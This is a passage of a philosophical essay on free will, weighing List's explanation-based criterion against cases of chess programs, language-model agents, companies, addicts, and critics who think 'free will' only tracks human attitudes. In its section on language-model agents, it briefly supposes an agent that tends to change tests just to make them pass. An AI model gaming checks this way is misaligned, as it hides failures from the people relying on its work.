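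List ascribes free will to a system only when explaining it as an agent that makes choices is *clearly superior* to explaining it in other ways. He therefore denies that a thermostat is free. One could say that it believes the room is too cold, wants the temperature to be 20 degrees and chooses to turn on the heating, but it is simpler to say that a switch closes whenever the temperature falls below 20, and this explanation leaves nothing out.

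List gives the same verdict on a chess program, which considers every legal move and makes the one that its scoring rule ranks highest. He says we could describe the program equally well without mentioning choice, as a fixed function that takes it from one position to the next. This is less convincing, because chess has far too many positions for anyone to list what the function does in each. In practice, we have to say that the program makes the move with the best score, and List acknowledges in a footnote that this description may not have eliminated choice. Dennett used chess computers as a standard example of machines that we should treat as rational if we want to beat them.

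The verdict is still harder to defend for programs that learn. Chai and Railton describe AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and came up with novel moves. No programmer wrote down how it evaluates a position. List says that if a system is so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible, we may ascribe free will to it as we do to people. AlphaZero seems to meet that standard, although it can only play board games. List allows for degrees of free will, so he could say that AlphaZero has a very small degree of it. His 2024 version of the argument required the choice-making explanation to be indispensable, which would have made it easier to exclude such programs.

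The case for explaining behaviour by choice is strongest for people. The woman who stayed with her sick father would have taken the job if he had recovered, and perhaps also if her sister had moved in with him. Once we know her reasons, we can see what these possibilities have in common, which we could not learn from a description of her neurons in each one.

People who act from compulsion are a problem for List, who says they do not meet his conditions for free will. Frankfurt's unwilling addict works out where to get the drug and how to pay for it. We explain this by his beliefs and desires, and by List's own argument, such an explanation presupposes that he has options. His craving also passes both tests for causal control. List could reply that the addict chooses how to get the drug but not whether to take it, since no reason would stop him. This reply is plausible, but it relies on reasons-responsiveness.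 It also means we have to apply List's test to each choice separately, because the best explanation of one action may not be the best explanation of another.

### Language-model agents

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding memory and tools that let it act on what it writes. Suppose such an agent has to fix a program that fails a test, and can change either the program or the test. It reads the documentation, finds that the test is out of date and changes the test. If the documentation had supported the test, it would have corrected the program instead. One could in principle explain all this as billions of multiplications, but a user would not learn from that why the agent left the program alone.

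An agent that behaves this reliably has a good claim to free will by List's standard. List aims to say what would qualify, so he does not argue that any current system does. The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela goes further in a 2025 paper, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*. He discusses Voyager, an agent that plays the video game *Minecraft*, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Voyager sets itself tasks (in a desert, it might decide to collect sand and cactus first), breaks them into steps and changes its approach when something goes wrong. Martela argues that the only workable way to explain either system is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.

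He concludes that both have "functional free will". He distinguishes this from "physical free will", which would require their intentions to alter physical chains of causes. He does not claim that either system is conscious. List objects to the distinction because it might make functional free will look like a lesser kind. List holds that free will exists only at the level of agency, in people as well as in machines.

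Whether language models have beliefs that explain what they do is partly an empirical question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief could predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease
- whether a player is the werewolf in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles
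- which of two versions of a social-science experiment produced the higher result

They put 16 questions to each model about each case. Some asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to test the patient. Smolin and Wilder represented the model's belief by a number *z* between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed that

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)),

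where *p* is the probability that the model answers yes. The number *a* reflects how readily it says yes to that question, and *b* how strongly its answer depends on its belief. For example, if *a* = 1.4 and *b* = 2, the model is more likely than not to recommend a test once *z* passes about one third. If *z* is 0.6, it recommends one about 90 per cent of the time. One third would be a sensible threshold for someone who thinks that missing a case is twice as bad as testing a healthy patient.

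Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from a model's answers to some questions and used it to predict the model's other answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of answers correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. They were much less accurate for weaker models. For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate even when the researchers fitted the formula to two of the areas and tested it on the third.

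This is good evidence that the best models respond consistently to something that works like a belief, but it does not show that they have free will in List's sense. A hospital calculator that gives each patient a risk score and recommends a test above a fixed threshold would fit the same formula, and we can explain what it does without treating it as an agent. The questions also specified what the models had to decide, and sometimes which costs to weigh, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they have goals of their own.

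Other researchers doubt that the intentional stance fits language models so well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a change of context can easily change what a model seems to believe, and that models often take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a model writes as a sailor on a sinking ship, we shouldn't infer that it believes it is at sea. But actors present a similar problem, and we explain their behaviour by separating what they believe from what their characters believe.

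*AI and World Models* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that people instinctively ascribe a mind to anything that can converse, and that language models use the language of feeling and belief because it is common in their training data. This is a good reason not to trust first impressions, but List can accept it because he wants us to compare explanations regardless of our instincts. The explanation that a model is only imitating people is also limited, because we would still need a person's beliefs and goals to predict what the model will do. To predict how it will repair an unfamiliar program, for example, we would have to ask what a competent programmer would do after reading the documentation.

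List argues that the free agent is the whole system that makes choices, and that the computer only implements it, as a brain implements a person. This is his reply to the objection that it can seem odd to say a laptop has free will because it is running a particular program. It is less clear where the system begins and ends with language models, because one model can hold many conversations at once. Smolin and Wilder found that models' beliefs changed meaningfully as the models reasoned about a case, so it may sometimes be better to attribute a belief to a single run than to the model as a whole.

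The philosopher Sven Nyholm has argued that machines act only in collaboration with the people who start and supervise them. List compares a system waiting for instructions to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant but not absent. The need for instructions is also a weaker objection now that AI agents can work for hours on a single one. An employee may likewise wait for her manager to give her a task and still make many choices in carrying it out.

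### Having choices and knowing that one has them

List's conditions do not mention self-awareness. In *Free Will – Even for Robots* (2000), John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, distinguished having choices from being conscious of having them, and argued that being conscious of them requires more structure in the agent. He thought that young children, and even fairly simple computer systems, could represent the thought "I can, but I won't" and act accordingly.

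A chess program has choices in McCarthy's sense. His later essay *Simple Deterministic Free Will* explained how a deterministic machine can choose by using a theory in which several actions are open to it. The program has to treat many moves as possible to compare them, although its code determines which one it will make. But an ordinary chess program does not represent itself as the one choosing. It cannot consider whether to stop playing, or notice that it has been too quick to give up its queen.

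Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, makes the idea of self-awareness more precise by dividing it into four abilities:

- *Self-knowledge*: knowing facts about oneself, such as how one works.
- *Self-location*: knowing that these facts apply to oneself, and acting accordingly. A system may know that assistants of a certain type should send regular updates without realising that it is one of them.
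- *Introspection*: learning about oneself from one's own internal states, without relying on training data or on information in the prompt.
- *Self-reflection*: evaluating one's own aims and values, and changing them as a result.

Knowing that one has choices seems to require at least self-location, because the agent must recognise the options as its own. Ward finds evidence that language models have some of these abilities. In one experiment, researchers trained models to make risky decisions, and the models could then describe this tendency, although nothing in that training data mentioned it. Ward knew of no tests of self-reflection.

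On List's account, free will does not require self-awareness, because an agent can have choices without any of these abilities. But self-awareness could give an agent some control over *how* it chooses, which an agent unaware that it has choices lacks. If the agent that repairs programs knew that it tended to change tests just to make them pass, it could check whether it was doing so again. Similarly, a man who knows that he agrees to things too readily can decide to sleep on every request.

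### Whether free will depends on who is explaining

An explanation that is infeasible for one observer may be easy for another, so if free will depends on which explanations are feasible, it seems to depend on how clever the observer is. It would be strange if a language model lost its free will because engineers had learned to explain everything it does in terms of its parts. On this view, progress in neuroscience could also take away people's free will.

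Dennett discussed a version of this objection in which Martians can predict everything people do from physics alone. He replied that they would still miss something real. They might foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he places an order for shares, but not see that he could have placed it in countless other ways with the same effect on the market. To see that, they would have to recognise all these possible movements as orders for the same shares.

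This reply also helps List. The movement of the committee member's arm depends on her intention, whether or not anyone can calculate what her neurons will do. His argument is stronger when it relies on such facts than on the practical difficulty of other explanations. But he then needs another way to exclude the thermostat, because the heating also depends on the setting of its dial. He could say that one simple mechanism in the thermostat does everything its supposed belief and desire would do, whereas a person's reasons can each take a huge variety of physical forms. That difference is objective, though it leaves the boundary vague.

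A related problem is that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could say in a conversation of limited length. It would seem to converse intelligently, but it would only be looking up replies. Its table of replies would be too long for anyone to read through, so the intentional stance would be the only practical way to predict what it would say.

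*Interrogating artificial agency* argues that we need to consider something's internal structure as well as its behaviour to decide whether it is an agent. List can agree, because he treats a good explanation only as evidence of agency and can say that what we know about the table outweighs that evidence. Dennett's definition makes that answer harder to give. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) similarly finds that language agents can have beliefs and desires according to many theories, but might not according to a theory that requires a mind built more like ours.

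### Whether companies have free will

Economists explain a company's behaviour by saying that it wants profits, compares options and chooses. If such explanations are evidence of free will, companies seem to have it. List accepts this conclusion, though some people will take it as a sign that the theory is wrong. He and Philip Pettit had argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that an organised group can be an agent in its own right.

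Part of their case is that a group's decisions may not match those of its members. Suppose that three directors have to decide whether to recall a product:

| | Is the product unsafe? | Must the company recall unsafe products? | Should it recall this product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

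If the company always follows the majority's answers to the first two questions, it will recall the product, even though two of the three directors think it should not. The recall is easier to explain by the company's own judgments than by what most of its directors want.

One could still explain what the company did by saying that each director voted and that all three followed the rule for combining their votes. This explanation treats the directors, but not the company, as agents, and it is not obviously worse. An economist studying prices may prefer to talk about the company, while a prosecutor may want to know what each director did. List needs the company-level explanation to be clearly better, and whether it is seems to depend on what one wants to explain.

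List also cites Kendy Hess, who argues that companies respond to reasons and act from motives of their own, and are therefore free and morally responsible. If she is right, a being can have free will without any experiences or any single point of view. Anyone who finds this absurd will probably reject List's conditions, but should say which further condition companies fail to meet.

### Whether this is still free will

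An incompatibilist may accept everything List says about explanation and still object that what he describes isn't free will. List answers that his conditions match what people care about in practice. A judge who asks whether a woman signed a contract of her own free will wants to know whether she was competent and acting without compulsion, not whether she could break the laws of nature or chose her own character.

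List also says that common sense treats a free choice as a "fork in the road", but this may help him less than he hopes. The study he cites for it is titled *Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism*. If most people think this, they want the fork to be open given everything about the past, not just at the level of agency.

He separates free will from moral responsibility, which he thinks also requires a capacity for moral thought. This makes his conclusion about machines less surprising, and also less important to anyone who cares about free will mainly because of blame.

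*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a critique of List by two researchers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, argues that he has confused free will with something weaker. It distinguishes three levels:

- *Functional autonomy*: a system pursues fixed goals flexibly, without people directing each step.
- *Strong free will*: it can also revise its ultimate goals in light of its values.
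- *Moral responsibility*: it is also sensitive to norms and can reflect on its reasons.

The critique holds that List's conditions describe only functional autonomy, and that no current AI system has more than that. It draws on Kane to argue that a goal developers wrote into a system does not originate with the system, however cleverly the system pursues it. It adds that revising ultimate goals requires felt experience and emotions such as guilt, because a being without them could not care about its values.

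The point about goals is the most important. Voyager chose its own tasks, but its designers had told it to discover as many different things as possible, and it could not decide that something else mattered more. Chai and Railton also say that people still set most of AI agents' goals, and that the agents are free to choose only sub-goals and plans. But Galen Strawson's regress shows that people did not choose their first goals either, so a goal's origin alone cannot separate people from machines.

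The ability to revise a goal is a better way to separate people from machines, because many people can give up even their deepest ambitions when they find reason to. But requiring this ability for every free choice seems too strict. A mother who can't stop caring about her children could still choose freely between two schools for them. Whether revising goals requires feeling is a separate question, and the critique mainly supports its answer with studies of people's attitudes to robots, which cannot show what free will requires.

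The other objections in *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* are weaker. The paper says that List treats descriptions of beliefs and goals as convenient summaries that play no causal role, but his condition of causal control requires an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions to make a difference to what it does.

The critique also warns that developers could escape blame by saying that the system made the decision. This worry has some basis, since Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, which announced Martela's paper, suggests that responsibility may move from the developer to the AI system. Martela is more careful in ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*. He says that when a dog attacks a child, people blame the dog and try to train it, but its owner is still responsible, and that a drone's developer would likewise carry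 the main responsibility for what it does. Even when the agent is undoubtedly free, as when a manager orders an employee to dump toxic waste, the manager is not excused because the employee could have refused.

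## Whether "free will" only names behaviour people find special

Some critics suspect that "free will" names no kind of control, and that people just apply the term to behaviour that puzzles, flatters or angers them. For example, the developer of a drone may insist that the drone chose its own target, while the victims' families insist that it only followed its program. The two sides could agree about everything the drone can do and still disagree about whom to blame. Arguments about human free will may often be like this.

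This is more radical than the scepticism of Caruso and Levy, who say what responsibility would require and argue that nobody meets the requirement. One can put the critics' argument like this:

1. No capacity that we can describe independently, without using "free" or an equivalent, fits all and only the cases that people call free.
2. People's use of the term follows their attitudes instead.
3. So the term names no capacity.

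The candidates for such a capacity give premise 1 some support. Responsiveness to reasons does well on the four tests, but a bird that leaves a bush when a hawk appears is somewhat responsive to reasons, and many people would not say it has free will. List's criterion, which is based on the best explanation of behaviour, faces a similar problem with chess programs.

Critics have defended premise 2 in three ways:

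- People call an action free when they do not know what caused it.
- They call it free because this flatters them or their species.
- They call it free because they want to praise or punish someone for it.

Each may be right about some cases, but they need different evidence.

### Ignorance of causes

Spinoza imagined a moving stone that was conscious. It would think itself free because it would be aware of trying to keep moving but not of the push that set it going. He thought people make the same mistake because they are aware of what they want but not of what makes them want it. His examples include a baby who believes that it freely wants milk and a drunk who believes he is freely saying what he will later wish he hadn't.

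Spinoza gave the word "free" a definite meaning. He called something free if it acts only from the necessity of its own nature, which in his view only God fully does. He also granted that people are free in the modest sense that they often act without anything forcing them against their will. His example of the stone may explain why people overestimate their freedom, but it does not show that they have none.

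Minsky (1968), in *Matter, Mind and Models*, comes closer to the critics' conclusion. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, observed that someone who thoroughly understands a machine feels no urge to say that it has a will. He thought people believe they have one themselves because they understand themselves so poorly. His explanation goes roughly as follows:

1. To answer questions about herself, a person uses a simplified model of her own mind.
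2. The model contains rules for some of what she does, such as getting irritable when she is hungry, but much of her behaviour fits no rule she knows.
3. She could put the rest down to chance, but being at the mercy of chance seems as humiliating as being at the mercy of rules. Minsky traces this to childhood, when people learn to resent anyone who forces them to do things. Later they resent the laws of nature in the same way.
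4. So she adds a third part to the model, which she thinks of as her will.
5. This part has no content, because whenever she notices a regularity in it, she moves it to the part that has rules.

Minsky expected intelligent machines to be just as confused and stubborn about free will as people are.

Ignorance of causes cannot be the whole explanation. Most people don't know what causes hiccups, but they don't think they hiccup freely. Knowing the cause of an action doesn't always make it seem less free, either. The woman who turned down the job abroad knows that she did it because her father is ill. Spinoza would say that she doesn't know why she cares about him so much. But if she remembered how he used to sit up with her when she had nightmares, she would probably not conclude that staying wasn't up to her.

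People's judgements of free will seem to depend more on what kind of cause a decision has than on whether they know it has one. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes experiments in which Nahmias and colleagues told some participants that a person's mental states completely caused his decisions, and told others that events in his neurons completely caused them. A strong majority of the first group judged him free and responsible, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of the second.

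Nahmias thinks that the people who read about neurons wrongly inferred that the man's reasons had no effect on what he did. If so, they judged him unfree because they thought he lacked a capacity, which counts against premise 2. But David Rose and Shaun Nichols have found evidence that people may first decide that someone is not free and only then conclude that his reasons had no effect. Minsky could also point out that an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires leaves most of the mechanism unexplained.

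### Pride in oneself and one's species

Friedrich Nietzsche's *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886) uses "freedom of the will" as a name for the enjoyment people feel when they order themselves to act and succeed. Nietzsche thought that what people call willing is a mixture of sensations, a thought and, above all, the feeling of giving an order. When someone makes herself get out of bed on a cold morning, she both gives the order and obeys it. Because she says "I" in both cases, she enjoys her success as though the order alone had produced it, much as a ruling class takes credit for whatever goes well in the country. Nietzsche had earlier called the doctrine of free will an invention of the ruling classes, who assume that they must be free wherever they feel strong.

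Nietzsche also mocks the wish to be ultimately responsible for oneself, comparing it to Baron Munchausen's attempt to pull himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Galen Strawson's Basic Argument makes much the same point. But Nietzsche rejects the idea of an *unfree* will as well, because he thinks people only imagine that causes compel them. He suspects that many who deny responsibility do so out of contempt for themselves, so if motives discredit beliefs, they discredit the denial of free will as well as the belief in it.

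Nietzsche says that in real life there are only strong and weak wills. The difference between them is still a difference in what people can do. If one person gets up when she has resolved to and another always stays in bed, the first has an ability that the second may lack, whatever either feels about it.

In four experiments reported in *People believe they have more free will than others*, Pronin and Kugler (2010) tested whether people credit themselves with more freedom than they credit others. In one, American students rated their own past and future decisions as less predictable than a roommate's. In others, people thought that more paths were open in their own futures than in their peers', and that intentions and desires would guide their own actions more than their peers'.

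People also thought that more *bad* paths were open to them than to others, so vanity does not explain these results very well. Pronin and Kugler suggest that people attribute others' actions to fixed personalities and their own to changing situations.

*Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?* (Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues, 2024) reports three repeats of the predictability experiment, with 1,031 participants in total. Participants rated how predictable events such as choosing a university or finding someone to marry were, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Among 47 students in Hong Kong, the average was 3.63 for their own lives and 4.34 for someone close to them. Among 126 American students, the averages were 4.25 and 4.57. This difference was borderline statistically significant, at about 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 in the original experiment.

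In the largest study, with 858 people, ratings of oneself and of others differed when each person rated only one of the two, but not when the same person rated both. Chandrashekar and colleagues argue that vanity would have produced a difference in both cases, so people had probably just failed to consider what other people's decisions are like from the inside. Some participants who rated both may instead have given similar ratings to avoid looking conceited.

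These ratings may also not measure beliefs about free will. Chandrashekar and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether ordinary people connect freedom with unpredictability.

*Forget the Folk* (Clark, Winegard and Baumeister, 2019) tested whether pride in the species leads people to reserve free will for humans. In the study, 201 people read an argument, supposedly by a biology professor, that other primates have free will. Some read that this would mean humans have the kind of free will that makes them responsible for what they do, while others read that it would mean humans don't. The argument was otherwise the same, but people judged it more favourably when it supported human free will. People who wanted to keep free will for humans alone should have rejected both versions. The participants seem to have cared more about protecting responsibility.

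### The wish to punish

The concept of free will has long helped justify punishment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many early modern philosophers thought that people would have little reason to be moral unless God judged them after death, and that such judgment required free will.

In *Free to punish*, Clark, Luguri and colleagues (2014) tested whether the wish to hold wrongdoers responsible leads people to believe in free will. Participants reported a stronger belief in free will after reading about an immoral action than after a neutral one, and a second study linked the increase to a stronger wish to punish. Students who thought someone in their class had cheated showed the same pattern. In another study, reading about immoral behaviour lowered people's opinion of research that casts doubt on free will. Belief in free will was also stronger in countries with more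 crime, but this is weak evidence because countries differ in many other ways.

In her dissertation, *A motivated account of free will belief*, Clark adds that participants thought morally bad historical figures had more freedom of choice than good ones. This would be less surprising if the bad figures included more dictators, who had more options than most people.

In 2021, Andrew Monroe and Dominic Ysidron published three attempts to replicate the 2014 findings. They found no consistent evidence that immoral behaviour strengthens people's general belief in free will, but people did credit the wrongdoer with more free will than someone who does nothing unusual. In a further experiment, people also credited more free will to someone who broke a norm in a good or strange way. Monroe and Ysidron concluded that people do this because they infer that someone who acts unexpectedly must really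 have wanted to, not because they are looking for an excuse to blame.

*Motivated Free Will Belief*, which Clark and two colleagues published in the same year, defends the original theory with 14 new studies of 4,014 people. In eight of them, the effect appeared even though participants rated the behaviour that made people want to punish as no more abnormal than the comparison behaviour. The article also pools earlier research. Across 22 studies, wrongdoing had a moderate effect on how much free will people credited to the wrongdoer (*r* = .25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Across 27 studies, the effect on general belief in free will was smaller (*r* = .13) and explained less than 2 per cent of the differences between people. It nearly vanished (*r* = .04) when researchers mixed the free will questions with others in a long questionnaire, as Monroe and Ysidron had done.

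The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. For judgments about the wrongdoer, it was .30 when the comparison group read about neutral behaviour but only .05 when that group read about something else bad. Both theories can explain this, because two bad actions differ less than a bad action and a neutral one, both in how strange they are and in how much people want to punish them. Clark and her colleagues call the evidence supportive but not decisive, which seems fair.

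If Monroe and Ysidron are right, people use "free will" for behaviour that stands out. Chandrashekar and colleagues mention another study in which people credited more free will to exceptional behaviour than to routine behaviour, especially when it came from personal choice rather than outside circumstances. But people can treat unusual behaviour as a sign of free will without using "free" to mean "unusual", because behaviour that stands out can be good evidence of choice. A customer who walks out with her shopping under her coat has almost certainly made a decision, whereas one who pays for it may do so without thinking.

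An experiment by Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, more directly challenges the idea that people have a settled concept of free will. Participants read about a deterministic universe. When asked in general terms, 86 per cent said that nobody there could be morally responsible. But when they read that a man in this universe had burned down his house to kill his wife and children, 72 per cent held him responsible. Nichols and Knobe thought strong emotion had distorted people's judgment. Later research has cast doubt on this, partly because people with a form of dementia that blunts emotion still held wrongdoers responsible in such cases. It remains unclear which answer is mistaken.

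### What people look for before they call someone free

Premise 2 would be doubtful if beliefs about an agent's abilities predicted who people call free. Monroe, Dillon and Malle (2014) tested this in *Bringing Free Will Down to Earth*. They described agents who differed in whether they could choose and whether they had a soul, including an ordinary human, a human whose thoughts could not control his behaviour, a cyborg and a robot. Participants judged how free and how blameworthy each agent was. Their beliefs about whether an agent could make choices strongly predicted both judgments, while their beliefs about whether it had a soul made little or no difference.

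The result is somewhat informative, because people could instead have cared mainly about souls or simply called every wrongdoer free. But "can make choices" is very close in meaning to "has free will", so the result may not satisfy critics who want an independent description of the capacity.

Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) found a similar contrast. Weakening people's general belief in free will did not change how much they blamed a wrongdoer, but information about whether that particular person could choose did change it. Earlier researchers had reported that people who read arguments against free will cheated more and punished less, but others have since failed to reproduce some of these effects.

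Attitudes and abilities can both influence how people use a word. In a 1950s study, students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a film of a rough football match between their universities. The Princeton students counted about twice as many fouls by Dartmouth players as the Dartmouth students did. Loyalty affected what they called a foul, but "foul" still named something that players did on the field. Likewise, an angry person may exaggerate how free a thief was without using "free" merely to express anger. So even if premise 2 is partly true, the conclusion does not follow without a further reason to think that attitudes alone guide how people use the word.

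### Free action as a natural kind

Premise 1 requires a capacity that fits *all and only* the cases people call free. Oisín Deery thinks this is too strict. In *Naturally Free Action* (2021), he argues that free actions are a natural kind, a group that exists in nature whether or not people classify its members correctly. On the theory he uses, the members of such a kind share features that tend to occur together because something causes them to. Robins typically fly, sing and have red breasts because they have common ancestors and breed with one another, but a robin that has lost a wing and never sings is still a robin.

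In free actions, the cluster might include knowing what one is doing, comparing options, and being able to respond to reasons. A basketball player who passes without thinking lacks one of these, but his pass could still belong to the kind. People could also be wrong about what the kind is like. For centuries people believed water was one of four basic elements, but they were still talking about water. If most people think free choices are undetermined, they too may be wrong about something real.

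But people have sometimes agreed on many examples of a thing that did not exist. In early modern Europe, neighbours often agreed about who was a witch, and the women they accused may have had much in common, such as being poor and quarrelsome. None of them had magical powers, and they were grouped together as witches because other people feared them. Deery therefore has to show that something in the agents makes the features of free action occur together.

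Sleepwalking gives him some evidence, because a sleepwalker seems to lose awareness, the ability to compare options and sensitivity to moral reasons all at once. Addiction fits less well, because Frankfurt's unwilling addict keeps most of these capacities and lacks only the power to act on his conclusion. "Free will" may also cover more than one natural kind, just as "jade" covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which people grouped together because they look alike. One kind might be the flexible control that birds and toddlers have, and another an adult's ability to examine her own motives.

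### Changing the concept

Manuel Vargas agrees with the critics that the ordinary concept of free will is flawed. In *Building Better Beings* (2013), he argues that many people think of free will as a power that conflicts with determinism, and that we have no good reason to believe we have such a power. He recommends changing the concept instead of giving it up, much as physicists did with "atom", which originally meant something indivisible.

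Vargas thinks praise and blame are justified if, over time, they make people better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. He therefore takes free will to be the capacity to recognise and act on these considerations in one's current circumstances. The same person might have this capacity at work, where he notices that a colleague is being unfair, and have much less of it in an angry crowd.

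Vargas's account answers critics who say people believe in free will because they want to blame others. He can admit that this wish shaped the concept and then ask whether blame does any good. If it does, and if it works only on people with a certain capacity, we have reason to name that capacity.

Some philosophers object that Vargas has changed the subject. A prisoner who asks whether he deserves to suffer may not care whether punishment makes people more sensitive to moral considerations. Vargas replies that people can deserve blame under a practice justified by its effects, much as a footballer can deserve a penalty under rules that exist to make the game better. But ten years in prison is a much greater loss than a penalty, and one might want a stronger justification for it.

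The capacity Vargas describes is also a moral one, so it does little to explain freedom in choices with no moral stakes. For those, we would still need a more general capacity, such as responsiveness to reasons of any kind.

### Concepts that depend on human responses

A concept can depend on how people respond to things without being arbitrary. Slugs can eat some mushrooms that would kill a person, so whether a mushroom is poisonous depends on who eats it, but "poisonous" still describes something real.

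P. F. Strawson gave human responses such as resentment a central place in his account of responsibility. He began with these responses, whereas many philosophers had first asked whether people have free will in order to find out whether resentment is justified. He thought that these "reactive attitudes" are too deeply rooted in human relationships for anyone to give them up because of a general theory such as determinism, and that they need no outside justification.

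Strawson still thought that people often revise these attitudes. They usually stop resenting an injury once they learn that it was an accident. If a stranger shouts at them because of a delusion, they may see him as someone to help or avoid, which Strawson called taking the "objective attitude". In both cases, they respond to facts about what the other person meant or understood. So critics may be right that talk of responsibility depends on people's attitudes, but those attitudes depend partly on the abilities of the person being judged.

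David Shoemaker develops this idea in *Response-Dependent Responsibility* (2017) by comparing blame with humour. Puns, slapstick and political satire may have nothing in common except that they merit amusement. Shoemaker argues that blameworthy actions likewise have nothing in common except that they merit a certain kind of anger. He can therefore accept something like premise 1 and still say that people make mistakes about what merits amusement or anger. A man in a bad mood may miss a good joke, and a jealous man may resent a harmless remark.

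Anger is less clearly like amusement in this respect. Courts in medieval France sometimes tried and executed pigs that had killed children. Shoemaker can say that the pigs did not merit the relevant kind of anger, but the obvious reason is that a pig cannot understand that killing a child is wrong, which is a fact about its abilities. We can usually give far fewer reasons of this kind for why a joke is funny.

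Shoemaker is also writing about responsibility, and some choices seem to be up to the chooser even though anger or gratitude would be inappropriate, such as a toddler's choice of the blue cup over the red one. If free will means only the control that responsibility requires, we can exclude the toddler, but then we need another word for the control she has.

### Doing without the words

David Chalmers offers a way to find out how much of a dispute is only about words. He discusses an example from William James, in which a squirrel clings to a tree trunk. As a man walks round the tree, the squirrel moves round it too, keeping the trunk between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it and behind it. Once people distinguish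 these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

Chalmers's test, from *Verbal Disputes* (2011), works roughly like this:

1. Ban the disputed word, along with any synonyms that people use to replace it.
2. Ask both sides to look for something they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute.
3. If they find something, the dispute was about more than the word. If they find nothing, it was probably verbal.

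He allows for an exception, because some concepts may be so basic that nobody can express them in other terms.

To apply the test here, we have to ban "free will", "free" and "up to her", as well as "could have chosen otherwise" unless people say which facts they are holding fixed. Some disputes then become much smaller. List and incompatibilists disagree about whether the woman choosing between tea and coffee could have had either, but they can agree that her tastes and indecision left both drinks possible, and that the exact state of her brain left only one. List and his critics in Tehran can also agree that an agent such as Voyager picks its own tasks but cannot give up the goal its designers gave it, so their remaining disagreement is largely about whether to label this free will or "functional autonomy".

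Other disagreements survive:

| | About what the agent can do | About how to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Sleepwalker | Can facts he is unaware of still engage his values and influence what he does? | Can someone deserve blame for harm he did not know he was doing? |
| Zombie | Can a being without feelings understand what is wrong with cruelty? | Does it make sense to resent or punish something that cannot suffer? |
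| Machine | Can it revise its main goals when it has reason to? | When should its developers answer for what it does? |

Neuroscientists could find out how much of the sleepwalker's ability to evaluate things still works in deep sleep. Levy would have to take account of the answer, and so would King and Carruthers, whether or not they used the word "free". They could still disagree about the woman who forgot her friend's birthday, even if they knew everything that had happened in her brain. That would be a moral disagreement about what people can fairly expect of one another.

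There is less to investigate about the zombie, because everyone already agrees on how it behaves and that it feels nothing. Nahmias and colleagues say that nothing matters to it, and their opponents say that its father's recovery does. If both sides also stop using the word "matters", they can agree that the zombie rearranges its life around its father and would feel no grief if he died. They may then disagree only about whether such a being could deserve blame, or about whether understanding cruelty takes more than being able to recognise it, explain it and avoid it.

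The questions about machines are more practical. Engineers can test whether an agent keeps pursuing a goal after finding good reasons to drop it, and whether its reasons affect what it does. Such tests will not show how to divide responsibility between an agent and its developers, but people can argue about that directly by asking who could have foreseen the harm and who could have prevented it.

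Banning the term "free will" also wouldn't settle Galen Strawson's dispute with compatibilists about whether punishment can ever be ultimately fair. Both sides can state their views without the term, and they may agree about every fact of psychology and physics. If they also banned "fair" and "deserve", they might have no other words for what they disagree about.
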